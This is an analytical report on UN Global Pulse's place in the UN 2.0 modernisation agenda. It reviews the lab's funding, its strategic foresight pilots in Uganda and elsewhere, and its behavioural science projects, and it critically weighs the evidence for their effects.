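# UN Global Pulse in the UN 2.0 agenda and its Quintet of Change

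## What is UN 2.0, and what part does it give to UN Global Pulse?

UN Global Pulse is the innovation lab of the United Nations Secretary-General. Its teams in New York, Helsinki, Kampala and Jakarta try out new methods and help other UN organisations adopt them. UN 2.0 is the programme of António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, to modernise the skills and culture of the whole UN system, which includes the Secretariat and many agencies, funds and programmes. These organisations are called "UN entities". The programme promotes five skills, called the Quintet of Change: data, innovation, digital, strategic foresight and behavioural science. Strategic foresight means using structured methods to explore several possible futures and make better decisions now. Behavioural science is the study of how people act and decide, and entities can use it to design policies and services.

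Guterres did not give Global Pulse the job of driving UN 2.0 when he set out the programme in September 2023, although it works with all five skills and sits close to his office.

### From big data to innovation lab

Global Pulse began in 2009, during the global financial crisis. World leaders were asking Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, how the crisis was affecting people in the countries where the UN worked, according to UN News' *The UN body with its finger on the pulse of sustainable development* (2015), but governments had no up-to-date figures. Ban told the General Assembly in 2011 that hard evidence about households often came in only after the harm had happened, according to UN News' *Ban urges greater use of data and new technologies* (2011). Meanwhile, mobile phones and other digital services were producing large amounts of real-time information. Global Pulse's job was to find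 out how the UN could use it.

In its early projects, UN Global Pulse looked for signs of trouble in social media, radio talk, anonymised phone records and satellite images. The Kampala team, for instance, turned radio speech in lesser-known languages into searchable text. According to the terms of reference for its trust fund, UN Global Pulse set up its offices in New York in 2009, Jakarta in 2012 (as a joint facility with Indonesia's planning ministry), Kampala in 2013 and Finland in 2021 (UN Global Pulse, 2023). In its annual report for 2018, it still described itself as an initiative for big data and artificial intelligence.

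In 2022, after internal reviews and what it calls a strategic realignment of the UN's innovation work, Global Pulse became the Secretary-General's innovation lab and took on foresight, behavioural science and the scaling of innovations alongside data. The New York headquarters shrank while the teams in Finland, Indonesia and Uganda grew, according to the International Association of Universities' profile *UN Global Pulse/Innovations Lab* (2023). The Finnish office had already brought foresight and scaling into the network, and it increasingly handled management and evaluation for the other offices.

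Since then Global Pulse has organized its work into three arms. Regional Hubs run local experiments with governments and UN teams. The Global Catalyst builds larger projects for several UN entities at once, such as DISHA, a platform for sharing AI models. The Global Capability Hub trains and advises UN staff in the quintet skills, so its work is the most directly relevant to UN 2.0.

### The trust fund

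Since May 2023, Global Pulse has paid for much of this from a pooled trust fund called the UN Global Pulse Network. A steering committee allocates the money. The Executive Office of the Secretary-General chairs the committee and makes the final decisions. The other voting members come from UNDP (the UN's development programme), the telecommunication agency ITU, the project-services office UNOPS and the office that coordinates UN development work. The fund has an initial term of five years, and UN Global Pulse hopes to extend it to at least 2030.

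Four contributors had deposited $9.38 million by the end of 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The dates come from the office's certified statements, *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) and its 2025 predecessor.

| Contributor | Deposits to end of 2025 | Paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | $4.77 million | 2024 |
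| UN Foundation / UN Partnership Office | $2.76 million | 2025 |
| Australia | $1.63 million | 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| United Nations | $0.22 million | 2024 |

A pooled fund is meant to let donors share the risk of projects that may fail. In an interview, the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Global Pulse* (2026), Global Pulse's portfolio manager, Talea von Lupin, compares it to venture capital and adds that when one donor steps back, others can step in. Judging by the accounts, though, each large donor so far seems to have paid for one arm of Global Pulse instead. The Global Capability Hub's main project received $4,726,789, which is exactly Finland's deposit less the fund's 1 percent fee. The Asia-Pacific hub's money matches Australia's first two years of deposits in the same way. The $2.1 million that went to DISHA in 2025 must have come largely from the UN Foundation's payment, since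 the only other deposit that year was half a million dollars from Australia.

That matters for UN 2.0 because Finland paid nothing further in 2025, and by the end of that year the Capability Hub's main project had spent $5.39 million, about $670,000 more than it had received. Global Pulse had rated a shortage of funds as a high risk in 2023. All the fund's projects together had spent $6.42 million by the end of 2025, and staff accounted for 86 percent of programme costs.

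### One paragraph in *Our Common Agenda*

UN 2.0 has a separate origin. In 2020, on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, Member States asked Guterres to recommend ways to meet present and future challenges. He answered in August 2021 with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report on the future of international cooperation. Most of it concerns matters between states, such as global public goods, the interests of future generations and a proposed Summit of the Future. In paragraph 123, Guterres discusses the UN itself. He announces "a wider transformation towards a United Nations '2.0'" and lists a quintet of change to speed it up, though this list differs from the one UN staff use today.

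| The quintet in 2021 | The quintet in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Data, analytics and communications | Data |
| Innovation and digital transformation | Innovation |
| | Digital |
| Strategic foresight | Strategic foresight |
| Behavioural science | Behavioural science |
| Performance and results orientation | |

The list still has five items because innovation and digital became separate items and performance and results orientation was dropped. Guterres gives no reason in the 2023 document for the change. Global Pulse was already using the new list in April 2023 and attributed it to *Our Common Agenda*. *Quintet of change*, an online glossary entry by UN Global Pulse, attributes a similar list to the same report. However, readers will not find the new list in that 2021 report.

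The programme still includes results. Guterres now treats them as part of organisational culture and promises more agile, results-focused planning and budgeting. But dropping results from the quintet is awkward. In 2021 that element was meant to keep the organisation focused on impact, learning and improvement, and an entity can acquire all five of the current elements without showing that they helped anyone.

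The fuller plan, the United Nations' *UN 2.0* (2023), followed in September 2023 as the eleventh policy brief in a series on *Our Common Agenda*. Guterres had written the first ten as proposals for Member States to consider before the 2024 Summit of the Future, where they adopted the Pact for the Future. The eleventh is meant to keep them informed about UN 2.0, which he writes "falls within my authority". A progress update that month, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2023), lists UN 2.0 among the roughly 80 percent of proposals that the UN system could take forward at once. Guterres could start without a vote, but he had no new mandate or budget line, and that lack shaped much of the design.

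### The five skills and where the UN stood

The policy brief has a chapter on each skill. Data expertise means improving how entities collect, handle, govern and use data from more varied sources. In the brief's example, UN experts help a government combine satellite images with weather and soil data so that subsistence farmers can choose higher-yielding crops. Innovation is the capacity to generate, test and scale up new ideas, such as using drones to carry medicines and blood to remote villages. Digital expertise means moving an organisation's technology, skills and processes towards digital services. Guterres gives the example of online classes for some of the 244 million children and young people who are out of school.

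Foresight covers methods such as horizon-scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), trend analysis and scenario development. A country with a low-lying coast might model several climate scenarios, work out which areas are likely to flood, and plan raised housing and sea defences before it needs them. The example for behavioural science is social protection, where millions of people never claim benefits they are entitled to. An entity that understands why can help a government simplify the forms, enrol people automatically or build trust in the scheme. All five examples describe what the UN could do with stronger skills. Guterres refers readers to an online portfolio of more than 500 cases for work in progress.

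The brief also has a starting point for each skill, and the gaps between them are large.

| Skill | Entities with a strategy | Another measure of capacity | Share of $350 billion in development assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 67% | Under 5% of staff work in modern data roles | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 60% | 90% of entities have innovation teams | 0.7% |
| Digital | Two thirds (2022) | About 40% think they can give Member States the best support | Under 0.4% |
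| Strategic foresight | 34% | Under a third consider their abilities advanced | About 0% |
| Behavioural science | About one fifth | Under 10% rate their abilities as advanced | About 0% |

The UN system was furthest behind in foresight and behavioural science, two of the fields that Global Pulse added to its original data work, so the lab has a clear opportunity there.

Counting strategies is an imperfect way to measure skill, because an entity can have either without the other. In innovation, for example, 90 percent of entities have teams but only 60 percent have strategies. Several of the other measures are the entities' assessments of themselves. Guterres footnotes the aid figures but cites no survey for the shares of entities, so an outsider could not repeat the count. "Strategy" also does not mean quite the same thing in each row. For behavioural science, the wording is that entities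 "have pursued a strategic approach", which is looser than having written a plan.

### How the change should happen

Guterres sums up the method as "shifting, not adding". Entities are to use existing resources to retrain their staff, rewrite job descriptions and move posts towards the new skills. He presents this as financial stewardship, but it was probably also the only option, since he had warned in 2021 that the causes of the UN's recent cash crisis remained partly unresolved. However, the brief asks Member States for a larger share of development assistance for the five fields, new aid categories for data and digital work, and support for pooled funds.

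Each entity also chooses its own path and speed. Guterres writes that some may put digital work first and others may need longer to adopt behavioural science.

To coordinate these separate efforts, he announced a UN 2.0 Accelerator, a three-year support programme for the whole system, to start in 2024. A temporary task team, coordinated by the Secretary-General's office, would do the daily work. It would offer coaches to leaders who want to begin, put training online, draft job descriptions for specialists in fields such as machine learning, and support the networks in which more than 15,000 staff already share advice on the five skills. It would also identify high-impact initiatives at country level that could produce evidence that the new skills bring benefits. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, where the heads of UN organisations meet under the Secretary-General, would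 oversee the Accelerator. The board's management committee would monitor progress and give guidance, in cooperation with its programme committee.

The road map runs from 2024 to 2026. In the first half of 2024, entities were to set their plans and targets and name a contact person for UN 2.0. They were then to steer staff towards training, change how they recruit and develop people, and build up joint centres of excellence. They were also to report to the Chief Executives Board, at first step by step and later periodically. The task team's own tasks included learning weeks, talent management playbooks, awards and an annual fair.

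Guterres's road map does not set a level that the UN system should reach by 2026 in any of the five skills. The metrics were still to come, and entities could tailor them to their own goals. Each entity would thus choose its pace, its targets and, to some extent, how its progress was measured, and then answer to a board made up of the heads of similar entities. If half of all entities had a foresight strategy by the end of 2026, the brief would give no basis for judging that a success or a failure.

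There are decent reasons for the loose design. A refugee agency and a telecommunication agency do not need the same amount of foresight, and a quota of behavioural scientists would be silly for some entities. Guterres also has limited power, because he runs the Secretariat but specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization answer to their own governing bodies. He promises to work within existing rules and mandates, and a plan that needed every governing body's consent might well have failed.

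These reasons support a voluntary pace better than they support the lack of targets. The UN system can agree on a common goal with a date. According to the same brief, all entities have committed to gender parity at every staff level by 2028. Parity is easier to count than foresight, and it makes sense to think before choosing a metric, but even a rough target for each row of the table above would have given the Chief Executives Board something to hold entities to. The UN has since added a UN 2.0 Action Plan, which its current website, *UN 2.0*, presents as a joint path towards the new capabilities.

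### Global Pulse's place in the plan

The text of the policy brief mentions Global Pulse once, near the end. Guterres explains there that the Accelerator will promote shared centres of excellence, where staff of different entities work together every day. As existing examples he lists the UN Futures Lab network for foresight, a joint facility for digital capacity, "the Global Pulse innovation laboratory", the Humanitarian Data Exchange, the UN's computing centre, a shared human resources centre and "many others". He writes that they "exemplify the potential of such inter-agency collaboration".

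So Global Pulse is a good example of something the programme wants more of, but it has no task in the road map and no duty to report on UN 2.0. The task team is responsible for coaching, training and scorecards, and even in foresight, Guterres lists the Futures Lab network by name rather than Global Pulse.

Global Pulse has described its role in stronger terms. On the page for its 2023 annual report, it says it "stands at the forefront of the UN's transformation" and is becoming a centre of excellence. Von Lupin says in her 2026 interview that it "plays a central role" in helping the UN evolve. In its annual report for 2025, *Scaling What Matters* (2026), Global Pulse says more modestly that it "contributed to the UN 2.0 agenda" by helping to turn ambition into practice.

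These claims don't strictly contradict the brief. A lab can be ahead of others in practice without a formal assignment, and Global Pulse has access that most UN teams lack because its fund's secretariat is in the Secretary-General's office. In April 2023, it listed the forthcoming brief among the agendas it shared, and it had made contributing to UN 2.0 frameworks one of its goals. It may have contributed to the programme in ways that the published text does not show.

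But Global Pulse's size makes it hard to describe as "central". The UN system has more than 100,000 civilian staff, and Global Pulse's trust fund had spent a total of about $64 for each of them by the end of 2025. Part of that went to projects with governments. UN Global Pulse's founding terms of reference describe it as a "support vehicle" for UN teams and stress its value to smaller entities that have few innovators of their own. That description fits the brief much better than the later ones do.

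Similar names make the lab's role look bigger than it is. The UN 2.0 Accelerator in the policy brief is the system-wide support programme under the Secretary-General's office, and UN Global Pulse does not run it. The lab runs the Global Pulse Accelerator Programme, which also started in 2024 and offers training and grants to UN teams with tested innovations; 22 teams had taken part by the end of 2025. The two are easy to confuse, partly because UN Global Pulse calls its own programme a "system-wide platform" that puts the principles of UN 2.0 into practice. UNDP's Accelerator Labs, which work at country level, are a separate network.

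## How does Global Pulse help UN entities learn strategic foresight?

Global Pulse began its foresight work in 2020, a year before Guterres included the skill in his first quintet. Finland's foreign ministry funded the project, which ran until 2022, according to UN Global Pulse's website for the project. In that time, Global Pulse trained more than 300 UN staff from 78 countries and ran over 15 experiments, according to UN Global Pulse's *2023 Annual Report* (2024).

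The School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation, designed and taught the courses. Learners worked on foresight experiments from their own jobs and discussed problems with the trainers in clinics. According to SOIF's *Building global foresight capability*, participants tried 24 methods across two courses and a series of masterclasses. There were about twenty learners for each finished experiment, so most people either shared one or never finished their own.

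UN Global Pulse reports that 75 percent of the people it surveyed after the training were still using foresight in their daily work. SOIF reports that more than 70 percent said they would use it in future. The figures may come from separate surveys, but an intention to use foresight is much weaker evidence of the training's effect than continued use, and neither organisation gives the number of replies.

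Two countries provide firmer evidence. In Madagascar, the Resident Coordinator Office (the office of the UN's senior development official in a country) was preparing a Cooperation Framework, the UN's multi-year development plan there. Each framework builds on a Common Country Analysis, the UN's assessment of what the country needs. In late 2022, UN agencies and ministries worked through possible futures in a series of workshops, and the analysis that came out in January 2023 focused on making people and institutions more resilient. But cyclones, drought, floods and locusts regularly hit the island, so the analysis might well have focused on resilience without the workshops.

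In Colombia, Global Pulse and the UN's population fund, UNFPA, helped the government ask young people and Afro-Colombian and indigenous communities what future they wanted. The National Development Plan now formally encourages public servants to use foresight. This is a better sign of influence than positive feedback from trainees, although the plan doesn't require public servants to use foresight.

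### The methods

Most of the methods are standard in the field. The UN Futures Lab's *UN Strategic Foresight Guide* (2023) briefly defines eleven of them and explains how foresight differs from forecasting. Forecasters use past data to make a prediction, while foresight practitioners look for changes that official data may not show for some time, then plan for several very different futures.

For example, a UN country team planning a school-meals programme that will buy food from nearby farmers could use four of the methods in turn.

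| Method | What the team does | In the school-meals example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Looks for early signs of change | Some farmers are switching from maize to a cash crop |
| Futures wheel | Traces the direct effects of a change, then the effects of those effects | Less local maize, then higher prices, then smaller portions |
| Scenarios | Combines uncertain developments into several different futures | Good or poor harvests, with steady or falling aid |
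| Wind tunnelling | Runs the plan through each future and looks for parts that fail | Buying only from local farmers fails when harvests are poor |

The team might then arrange a second supplier, or decide in advance what to cut first if aid falls. The first three methods produce material for discussion, but wind tunnelling tests the plan itself, and a team can easily stop before reaching that step. The UN Futures Lab warns that connecting foresight to decisions is "often the hardest part" and advises teams to begin by asking which decisions the exercise will inform.

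The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) consulted scientists and others in a global horizon scan, and Global Pulse gave technical support to its regional workshop in Africa. The scan produced a great deal of information, but country offices couldn't easily access or use it. Global Pulse then began working with the Resident Coordinator in Mozambique, a country with severe floods, to apply the findings.

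Global Pulse also teaches through games, so that people with no background in foresight can take part. One, FutureCast, won an award from the Association of Professional Futurists. Another, Buzzing Futures, is a card game about the decline of pollinators that Global Pulse made after Slovenia's embassy in the Nordics approached it. Slovenia's foreign ministry sent the game to its embassies around the world, and people had downloaded it about 200 times by the end of 2025, according to UN Global Pulse.

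A game or scenario can also make a case for a plan without testing it. In 2023, Global Pulse used games in Uganda to show officials two futures. In one, the country had adopted a national data strategy and benefited. In the other, it had neglected to adopt one and depended on other countries, and large technology companies might control its data. The games may have persuaded people that a strategy mattered, but they could not expose a flaw in the strategy, because the outcome depended only on whether Uganda had one. In a wind-tunnel exercise, the team tests a plan by keeping it fixed and changing the world around it.

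### The UN Futures Lab

The UN Futures Lab is responsible for foresight across the UN system. Guterres proposed it in *Our Common Agenda*, along with four other foresight measures, such as regular reports on global risks. For *Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022), The Millennium Project, a foresight research group, surveyed 189 professionals from 54 countries about the five measures, and over half rated the Lab the most critical. About half the panel had worked in foresight or a related field for at least twenty years, so their support for a lab is unsurprising and less useful than their reasons for it. Panellists complained that the UN had no high-level body for foresight, which had led to fragmented work and lost learning.

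The Secretary-General's office set up the UN Futures Lab in 2023. A team called the Global Hub runs it, and UNOPS handles its administration. The Lab requested $1,877,529 for 2025, 83 percent of it for staff (UN Futures Lab, 2024). The request equals about a fifth of all the money donors had paid into Global Pulse's trust fund by the end of 2025. The Lab manages a community of practice of about 2,250 people, which it hoped to expand to 3,000 within the year. It also keeps a roster of experts, briefs decision-makers and publishes research, such as UN Futures Lab and International Science Council's *Shaping the future*, a collection of 14 case studies from the Global South.

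The Lab and Global Pulse do much of the same work. Both train UN staff, write tools and help country teams with their plans. Their stated roles differ, however. *PSFN x APF* (2025), the Association of Professional Futurists' notice for a joint briefing, describes the Lab as promoting foresight and its coherence across the UN, and Global Pulse as strengthening innovation skills. The UN's Development Coordination Office (DCO), which oversees the Resident Coordinator system, also has a foresight guide. A country office that wants to learn foresight can therefore start with the Lab's guide, the DCO's guide or the free course that Global Pulse put online in 2023.

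Another guide costs little compared with separate teams of trainers. The Lab plans to avoid duplication by mapping what others do, and it rates confusion with other foresight collaborations as a low risk. However, the only risk in its register that it calls "likely" is that the UN's foresight community may start out willing to work together and then lose trust. The document also gives examples of what six UN partners contribute to the Lab's work. Global Pulse is not one of them, although it and the Lab had just spent a year running a pilot together.

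The UN80 reform has since brought in two more organisations, the UN's economic and social affairs department and its trade and development body, to lead work on strategic foresight. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) lists foresight as one of three subjects for pilot "Joint Knowledge Hubs", which are meant to pool expertise and remove duplication.

### The 2024 pilot

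The joint pilot was meant to bring foresight into Cooperation Frameworks while country teams were writing them. The Futures Lab managed it in partnership with the DCO. Global Pulse helped deliver the training, supported individual countries and led the monitoring and evaluation, according to its annual report for 2024, *Innovating for a Future-Ready United Nations*.

Resident Coordinator Offices in 33 countries took the foundational training, which included horizon scanning, futures wheels and wind tunnelling. Eight of these offices then got individual support. In total, the pilot reached 281 UN staff and 83 people from outside the UN.

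The project's web page, UN Global Pulse's *UN Resident Coordinator Office Foresight Training*, gives slightly different figures. By its count, twelve countries got individual support, the number originally planned, and that support alone reached 235 UN staff and the same 83 others. If both sets of figures cover the same period, only 46 UN staff took only the foundational training, or about two for each remaining office. This estimate is rough because the web page may be more recent than the annual report, but it suggests that most of the teaching happened in a small group of countries and that the figure of 33 makes the pilot sound broader than it was.

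The UN has 130 Resident Coordinator Offices serving 162 countries and territories. The pilot reached a quarter of the offices and about 20 percent of the countries and territories in one year. This is the fairer measure for a pilot aimed at country offices, and reaching a quarter of them is respectable. The 281 people involved are under 0.3 percent of the UN system's more than 100,000 staff, which matters because UN 2.0 is supposed to change the whole system.

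UN Global Pulse names four countries where something changed:

- In Argentina and South Africa, teams included foresight exercises in the Common Country Analysis.
- In Mexico, the team used foresight in its theory of change, the part of the plan that explains how the UN's work should lead to the results it wants.
- In Argentina and Côte d'Ivoire, teams began to use foresight tools in routine planning.

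These are changes in how people plan. Global Pulse doesn't report a priority, budget or project that changed as a result, though it may be too early for that. The pilot could also have a wider effect because the DCO is using lessons from it in new guidelines for designing Cooperation Frameworks. Guidelines reach every country team, including those that sent no one to a workshop.

The survey evidence is weak. Seventy percent of respondents found the exercises valuable for their country analysis and Cooperation Framework, but the annual report gives no response rate or comparison group. People who liked the training were probably more willing to respond. Global Pulse was also evaluating training it had helped deliver, and it does not appear to have published a separate evaluation.

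The UN's evidence for foresight in general has a similar weakness. The UN Futures Lab calls foresight "a proven method" and cites Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, Finland's welfare policies and a UNICEF youth fellowship. These examples show people using foresight, but not what they would have decided without it. The Lab rightly plans to evaluate how far its tools and events lead to changed behaviour or new policies. But one of its headline targets for 2025 is to raise the resilience of the multilateral system from 30 to 50, with no unit given.

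Nearly 100 Resident Coordinator Offices did not take part in the pilot, and many of them will write Cooperation Frameworks in the same years as the participating offices. An outside evaluator could compare the two groups of plans and see which teams adjusted faster when aid fell or a crisis hit. The trained offices may have been more motivated from the start, which would bias the result, but donors would still learn more from this comparison than from a satisfaction score.

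Using foresight in Cooperation Frameworks may also have little effect. A system-wide evaluation covering 2019 to 2025, published by the UNSDG (the group of UN entities that work on development), concludes that the frameworks "have not significantly influenced substantive programming decisions". If UN agencies mostly make those decisions elsewhere, even an excellent, well-tested framework may change very little in the country. Foresight might have more effect in the agencies' own country programmes.

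### Uganda's Cooperation Framework

Uganda is a good place to check the claims because the finished plan is public. The work there began with regional training for African offices in June 2024. From August, Global Pulse's Kampala team ran workshops for about 25 to 30 people from a UN technical working group and the deputy heads of UN agencies.

Participants combined the country analysis with a map of current trends to develop three kinds of plausible future, in which funding shrank, governance shifted or the region became unstable. They then tested the draft framework against each one to see which parts would still work. According to UN Global Pulse, the final framework records that foresight informed its design. It also sets aside time and resources for "adaptive checkpoints", at which staff reassess their assumptions and correct course.

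UN Uganda's *Uganda UN Sustainable Development Cooperation Framework 2026-2030* supports the first claim. Its chapter on the plan's design describes the plan as informed by "data, foresight and inclusive consultations". The country team had identified twelve development challenges, such as weak governance, unplanned urban growth and a poor fit between schooling and jobs. It used foresight techniques to work out which of them keep the others going, and gave those priority. This differs somewhat from the stress test that Global Pulse describes, since the passage doesn't mention testing a draft.

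The plan's list of risks contains traces of the three futures. UN Uganda includes funding cuts and regional unrest, and it assumes a smooth political transition after the 2026 elections. But donors were already cutting aid, and Uganda hosts more than 1.9 million refugees and asylum seekers, mainly from countries in the region, so a team with no foresight training would surely have listed the same risks.

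According to the plan's summary, regular reviews, annual reporting and a midterm review will help the UN adapt to changing conditions. These checkpoints fit the claim, but the Futures Lab's guide describes midterm reviews as an ordinary occasion for a wind tunnel test, so having one is not in itself a sign of foresight. If staff run the plan through new scenarios at the review and move money as a result, that will be better evidence that the training has lasted.

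The main gap in the account is that Global Pulse names no priority the team dropped or rewrote because it failed in one of the three futures. The workshops clearly influenced the text, and UN Uganda even commits to advising the government on using foresight in public policy. But it is much harder to tell whether the workshops changed what the UN will do in Uganda.

### Uganda's Digital Agriculture Strategy

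The other Ugandan case is more convincing because Global Pulse reports specific faults and what happened to them. More than 70 percent of Uganda's 46 million people make a living from farming, directly or indirectly. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had led work on a strategy to help the agriculture ministry modernise the sector with data and technology. In 2025, Global Pulse's teams in Uganda and Finland helped FAO test the strategy.

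Between 15 and 20 people from FAO and the ministry took part in four scenario workshops. They assessed each of the strategy's five pillars against different futures for technology access, governance, funding and farming, and about 30 more people joined later sessions to check the recommendations. UN Global Pulse describes four weaknesses that came to light:

- Some measures were too abstract and had little to do with farmers' daily reality.
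- The strategy relied heavily on policy amendments, which can take up to a decade in Uganda.
- Its revenue models assumed a stable economy.
- Putting technology first risked making farmers' work more complicated.

FAO and the ministry then shifted their approach to digital agriculture to start with what farmers need, rather than focusing mainly on rolling out technology. The revised strategy has more flexible governance and practical steps that can go ahead without waiting for slow policy changes. Global Pulse does not say what replaced the revenue models.

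This is close to what a wind tunnel test should do, and an outsider with both versions of the strategy could check it. It is less clear how much the scenarios contributed. Scenarios are good at exposing faults like the one in the revenue models, which appears only when conditions change, but an experienced reviewer could have spotted the other faults by reading the draft or talking to farmers. The core group consisted of managers and technical staff. Global Pulse doesn't mention whether any farmers came to the later sessions, which is odd given that the strategy is now said to start from their needs.

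Foresight4Food's *Final country report FoSTr Uganda* (2025) describes another foresight programme in Uganda, which used stress tests and other participatory methods with policymakers and others to plan changes to the country's food system. Global Pulse reports that most of its partners had not come across such tools before, so the two programmes may have reached different people. But if the ministry's planners come to use foresight routinely, it will be hard to tell which programme they learned it from.

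## What does Global Pulse do in behavioural science, and how does that compare with its data and innovation work?

Behavioural science was one of the UN's two weakest skills in 2023, and Global Pulse has done fairly little to strengthen it. Most of the work the lab labels behavioural science consists of workshops on storytelling, imagination and teamwork. Its data work is much better tested than its behavioural science work.

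### Who builds behavioural science in the UN

Most of the UN's capacity-building in behavioural science happens outside Global Pulse. The UN Innovation Network, an informal community of staff interested in new methods, hosts a UN Behavioural Science Group with over 1,000 members from more than 60 UN entities, according to the network's web page *Behavioural Science*. The group runs webinars and Behavioural Science Weeks, and a pilot fellowship scheme places outside behavioural scientists on UN projects.

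In 2021, members of the group helped the Secretary-General's office write a Guidance Note, in which Guterres urged entities to invest in behavioural science and work on it together. The UN Innovation Network's *Practitioner’s Guide to Getting Started with Behavioural Science* builds on that note. The guide's approach is to find out what stops people from doing something, design a remedy and measure whether it works.

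Behavioural science differs from ordinary campaigning largely in its use of measurement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Behavioural Science Report* (2021) gives the example of a recycling campaign with messages about good practice. The campaign may try to change behaviour, but it isn't behavioural science unless its designers draw on the field's principles and rigorous methods. Guterres's UN 2.0 policy brief lists randomised controlled trials, field experiments, long-term studies and journey mapping (following someone's path through a service step by step) as methods for studying behaviour. It also lists ways of influencing choices, such as nudges and better defaults (what happens if a person does nothing).

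The International Labour Organization (ILO) ran such a trial in Argentina. It randomly divided 180,000 households into two groups and sent one group a letter about their duty to register domestic workers for social security and how to do so. The UN Innovation Network reports that about two more households per thousand registered a worker in the group that received the letter. This was an increase of 8.9 percent, because few households registered without the letter. Letters are also cheap to send. Because the households were assigned at random, the ILO could attribute the difference to the letter.

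### Global Pulse's field trial in Indonesia

Global Pulse has also attempted a trial of this kind. In 2019, its Jakarta lab worked with the secretariat of Indonesia's financial inclusion council and the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural research to public policy. Over half of Indonesian adults had a bank account, but 30 percent of account holders hadn't used theirs in the past year. Some customers bank through agents, who are mostly neighbourhood shopkeepers. For eight weeks, the team sent agents comics, posters and WhatsApp messages urging them to offer to deposit customers' small change.

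The messages drew on behavioural research. One gave agents a rule of thumb to ask whenever the change is under 5,000 rupiah (about 35 US cents). Another suggested asking five customers a day, deliberately more than the average agent would meet, because a high number can lead people to set themselves higher targets.

The Behavioural Insights Team and Pulse Lab Jakarta's *#JustSaveIt* (2020) acknowledges that the evaluation went badly. The team couldn't randomise individual agents, since they would probably have shared the messages with each other, so it compared whole areas. The partner bank allowed only twelve, of which at most four could receive the campaign. With so few areas, chance can easily produce two groups that differ from the start. Customers in the campaign areas were 10 percentage points less likely to make a deposit in the final month. The team thought a few WhatsApp messages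 were very unlikely to have caused this and attributed it to failed randomisation.

Interviews were more informative. Agents liked the messages, but none of the interviewees who were new to the idea took up the habit, partly because some were short of cash. The team concluded that it could not recommend the campaign for Indonesia's whole agent-banking system.

Global Pulse's entry in the 2021 UN report presents the project more favourably. There, the trial "did not find a large impact", and the lab recommends using the campaign when new agents join, according to the UN Innovation Network. This recommendation can be reconciled with the original report, which also advises reaching people when they are likely to form new habits. But the 2021 entry omits the drop in deposits and the original advice against a general roll-out.

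Still, this is probably the best behavioural science Global Pulse has done. The team targeted a specific behaviour, tried to measure it, and saved the bank from spending money on something that didn't seem to work. If the team had only asked agents whether they liked the messages, the campaign would have looked like a success.

Global Pulse doesn't appear to have published another field trial since. By 2022 it had a specialist team for "Social Systems/Behavioural Design", which combined qualitative analysis with design principles, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

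### Workshops in Brazil and Mexico

In 2024, the behavioural science chapter of Global Pulse's annual report covered one project, on "speculative storytelling". Global Pulse and CoFUTURES, a group at the University of Oslo, held workshops in São Paulo and Tijuana with 16 participants each. People from 13 civil society organisations and four UN entities used card games and mythology to describe futures they wanted for their communities. Participants told the organisers they were keen to use the tools, and several agencies were interested in trying them in areas such as disaster risk. Global Pulse said it had observed "no formal structural changes" in policies or institutions, though the workshops helped shape planned pilots with at least two agencies.

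The project's second phase, in 2025, was more practical. Brazil's Resident Coordinator Office had noticed that evaluation and communications teams across the country's 24 UN agencies rarely worked together. Communications teams had to write about the UN's achievements without seeing the evaluation teams' data on them early enough. Global Pulse brought 35 people to Brasília for three days to work out what was going wrong and practise combining figures with stories.

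UN Global Pulse says that everyone who answered the survey had learned something new, and that 60 percent reported significant new insights. It also reports more willingness to collaborate and some new working relationships, but no formal change in policy. Learning something new in three days is a very low standard. The Resident Coordinator Office could find out more by checking whether communications staff received the data earlier in the next reporting cycle, and whether they still did a year later.

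### COM-B in Colombia

The Colombian project is closer to what Guterres describes in the brief. The Resident Coordinator Office there wants UN agencies to plan together with local governments and communities, and in 2025 it began testing this in three departments, Cauca, Guaviare and La Guajira. The office could count plans and meetings, but it had no good way to tell whether people were working together differently. Global Pulse ran three workshops for about 25 people from more than 15 UN entities to help the office define and measure the change.

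They used a model called COM-B, which treats behaviour (B) as the result of three conditions. Capability (C) means having the knowledge and skills to do something. Opportunity (O) covers circumstances outside the person, such as time, money, rules and colleagues' expectations. Motivation (M) includes both deliberate goals and habits. If any one of the three is missing, the behaviour probably won't happen, so the first step is to find out which one is missing.

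Suppose two agencies in La Guajira keep planning separate water projects for the same villages. The target behaviour might be for their local managers to agree on one plan before either agency submits a budget. A team using COM-B would look for several kinds of obstacle.

| Condition | Possible obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The managers have never written a joint budget | Training and a worked example |
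| Opportunity | Each headquarters approves budgets separately, months apart | A shared deadline or a joint fund |
| Motivation | Managers get credit only for their own agency's results | Counting joint results in performance reviews |

The model is useful because it can show that a popular remedy will not work. For example, if the budget deadlines are preventing a joint plan, training will not produce one.

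That may well be the situation in Colombia, where UN Global Pulse lists the obstacles to joint planning as separate mandates, centralised funding and approval, top-down programmes and uneven local participation. Most of these belong under opportunity, and a local workshop can't do much about how a headquarters approves money. The obstacles suggest a need to change rules more than mindsets, though Global Pulse may be right to conclude that localising the UN's plans is "as much about changing mindsets and behaviours" as about better tools.

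The project has so far produced early insights and material for a monitoring framework that is still in development. Global Pulse also reports "early signals" that staff pay more attention to uncertainty and local behaviour. The pilot reaches an estimated 2.7 million people. That figure appears to be roughly the whole population of the three departments, and it does not measure how many people have noticed a difference.

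### The case for imagination

This work fits the brief's definition of behavioural science unevenly, even though that definition includes sociology and communications as well as psychology and economics. On a generous reading, the Brasília workshop qualifies, because it dealt with how staff behave and began with ethnographic research (close observation of people at work). The Colombia work qualifies more clearly, because it is a diagnosis that someone could later test. The São Paulo and Tijuana workshops fit poorly. Imagining a better future for a city is worthwhile, but it is foresight, and it doesn't show why people act as they do or what would change their behaviour.

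Global Pulse argues that UN 2.0 requires a new culture as well as technical skill. *The Most Creative Look to the Future*, which takes its title from a line in *Our Common Agenda*, argues that a modern UN has to make creative practice part of its work. The lab wants staff and communities to be able to imagine possibilities beyond their present experience, and it wants the people affected by a problem to help shape the response.

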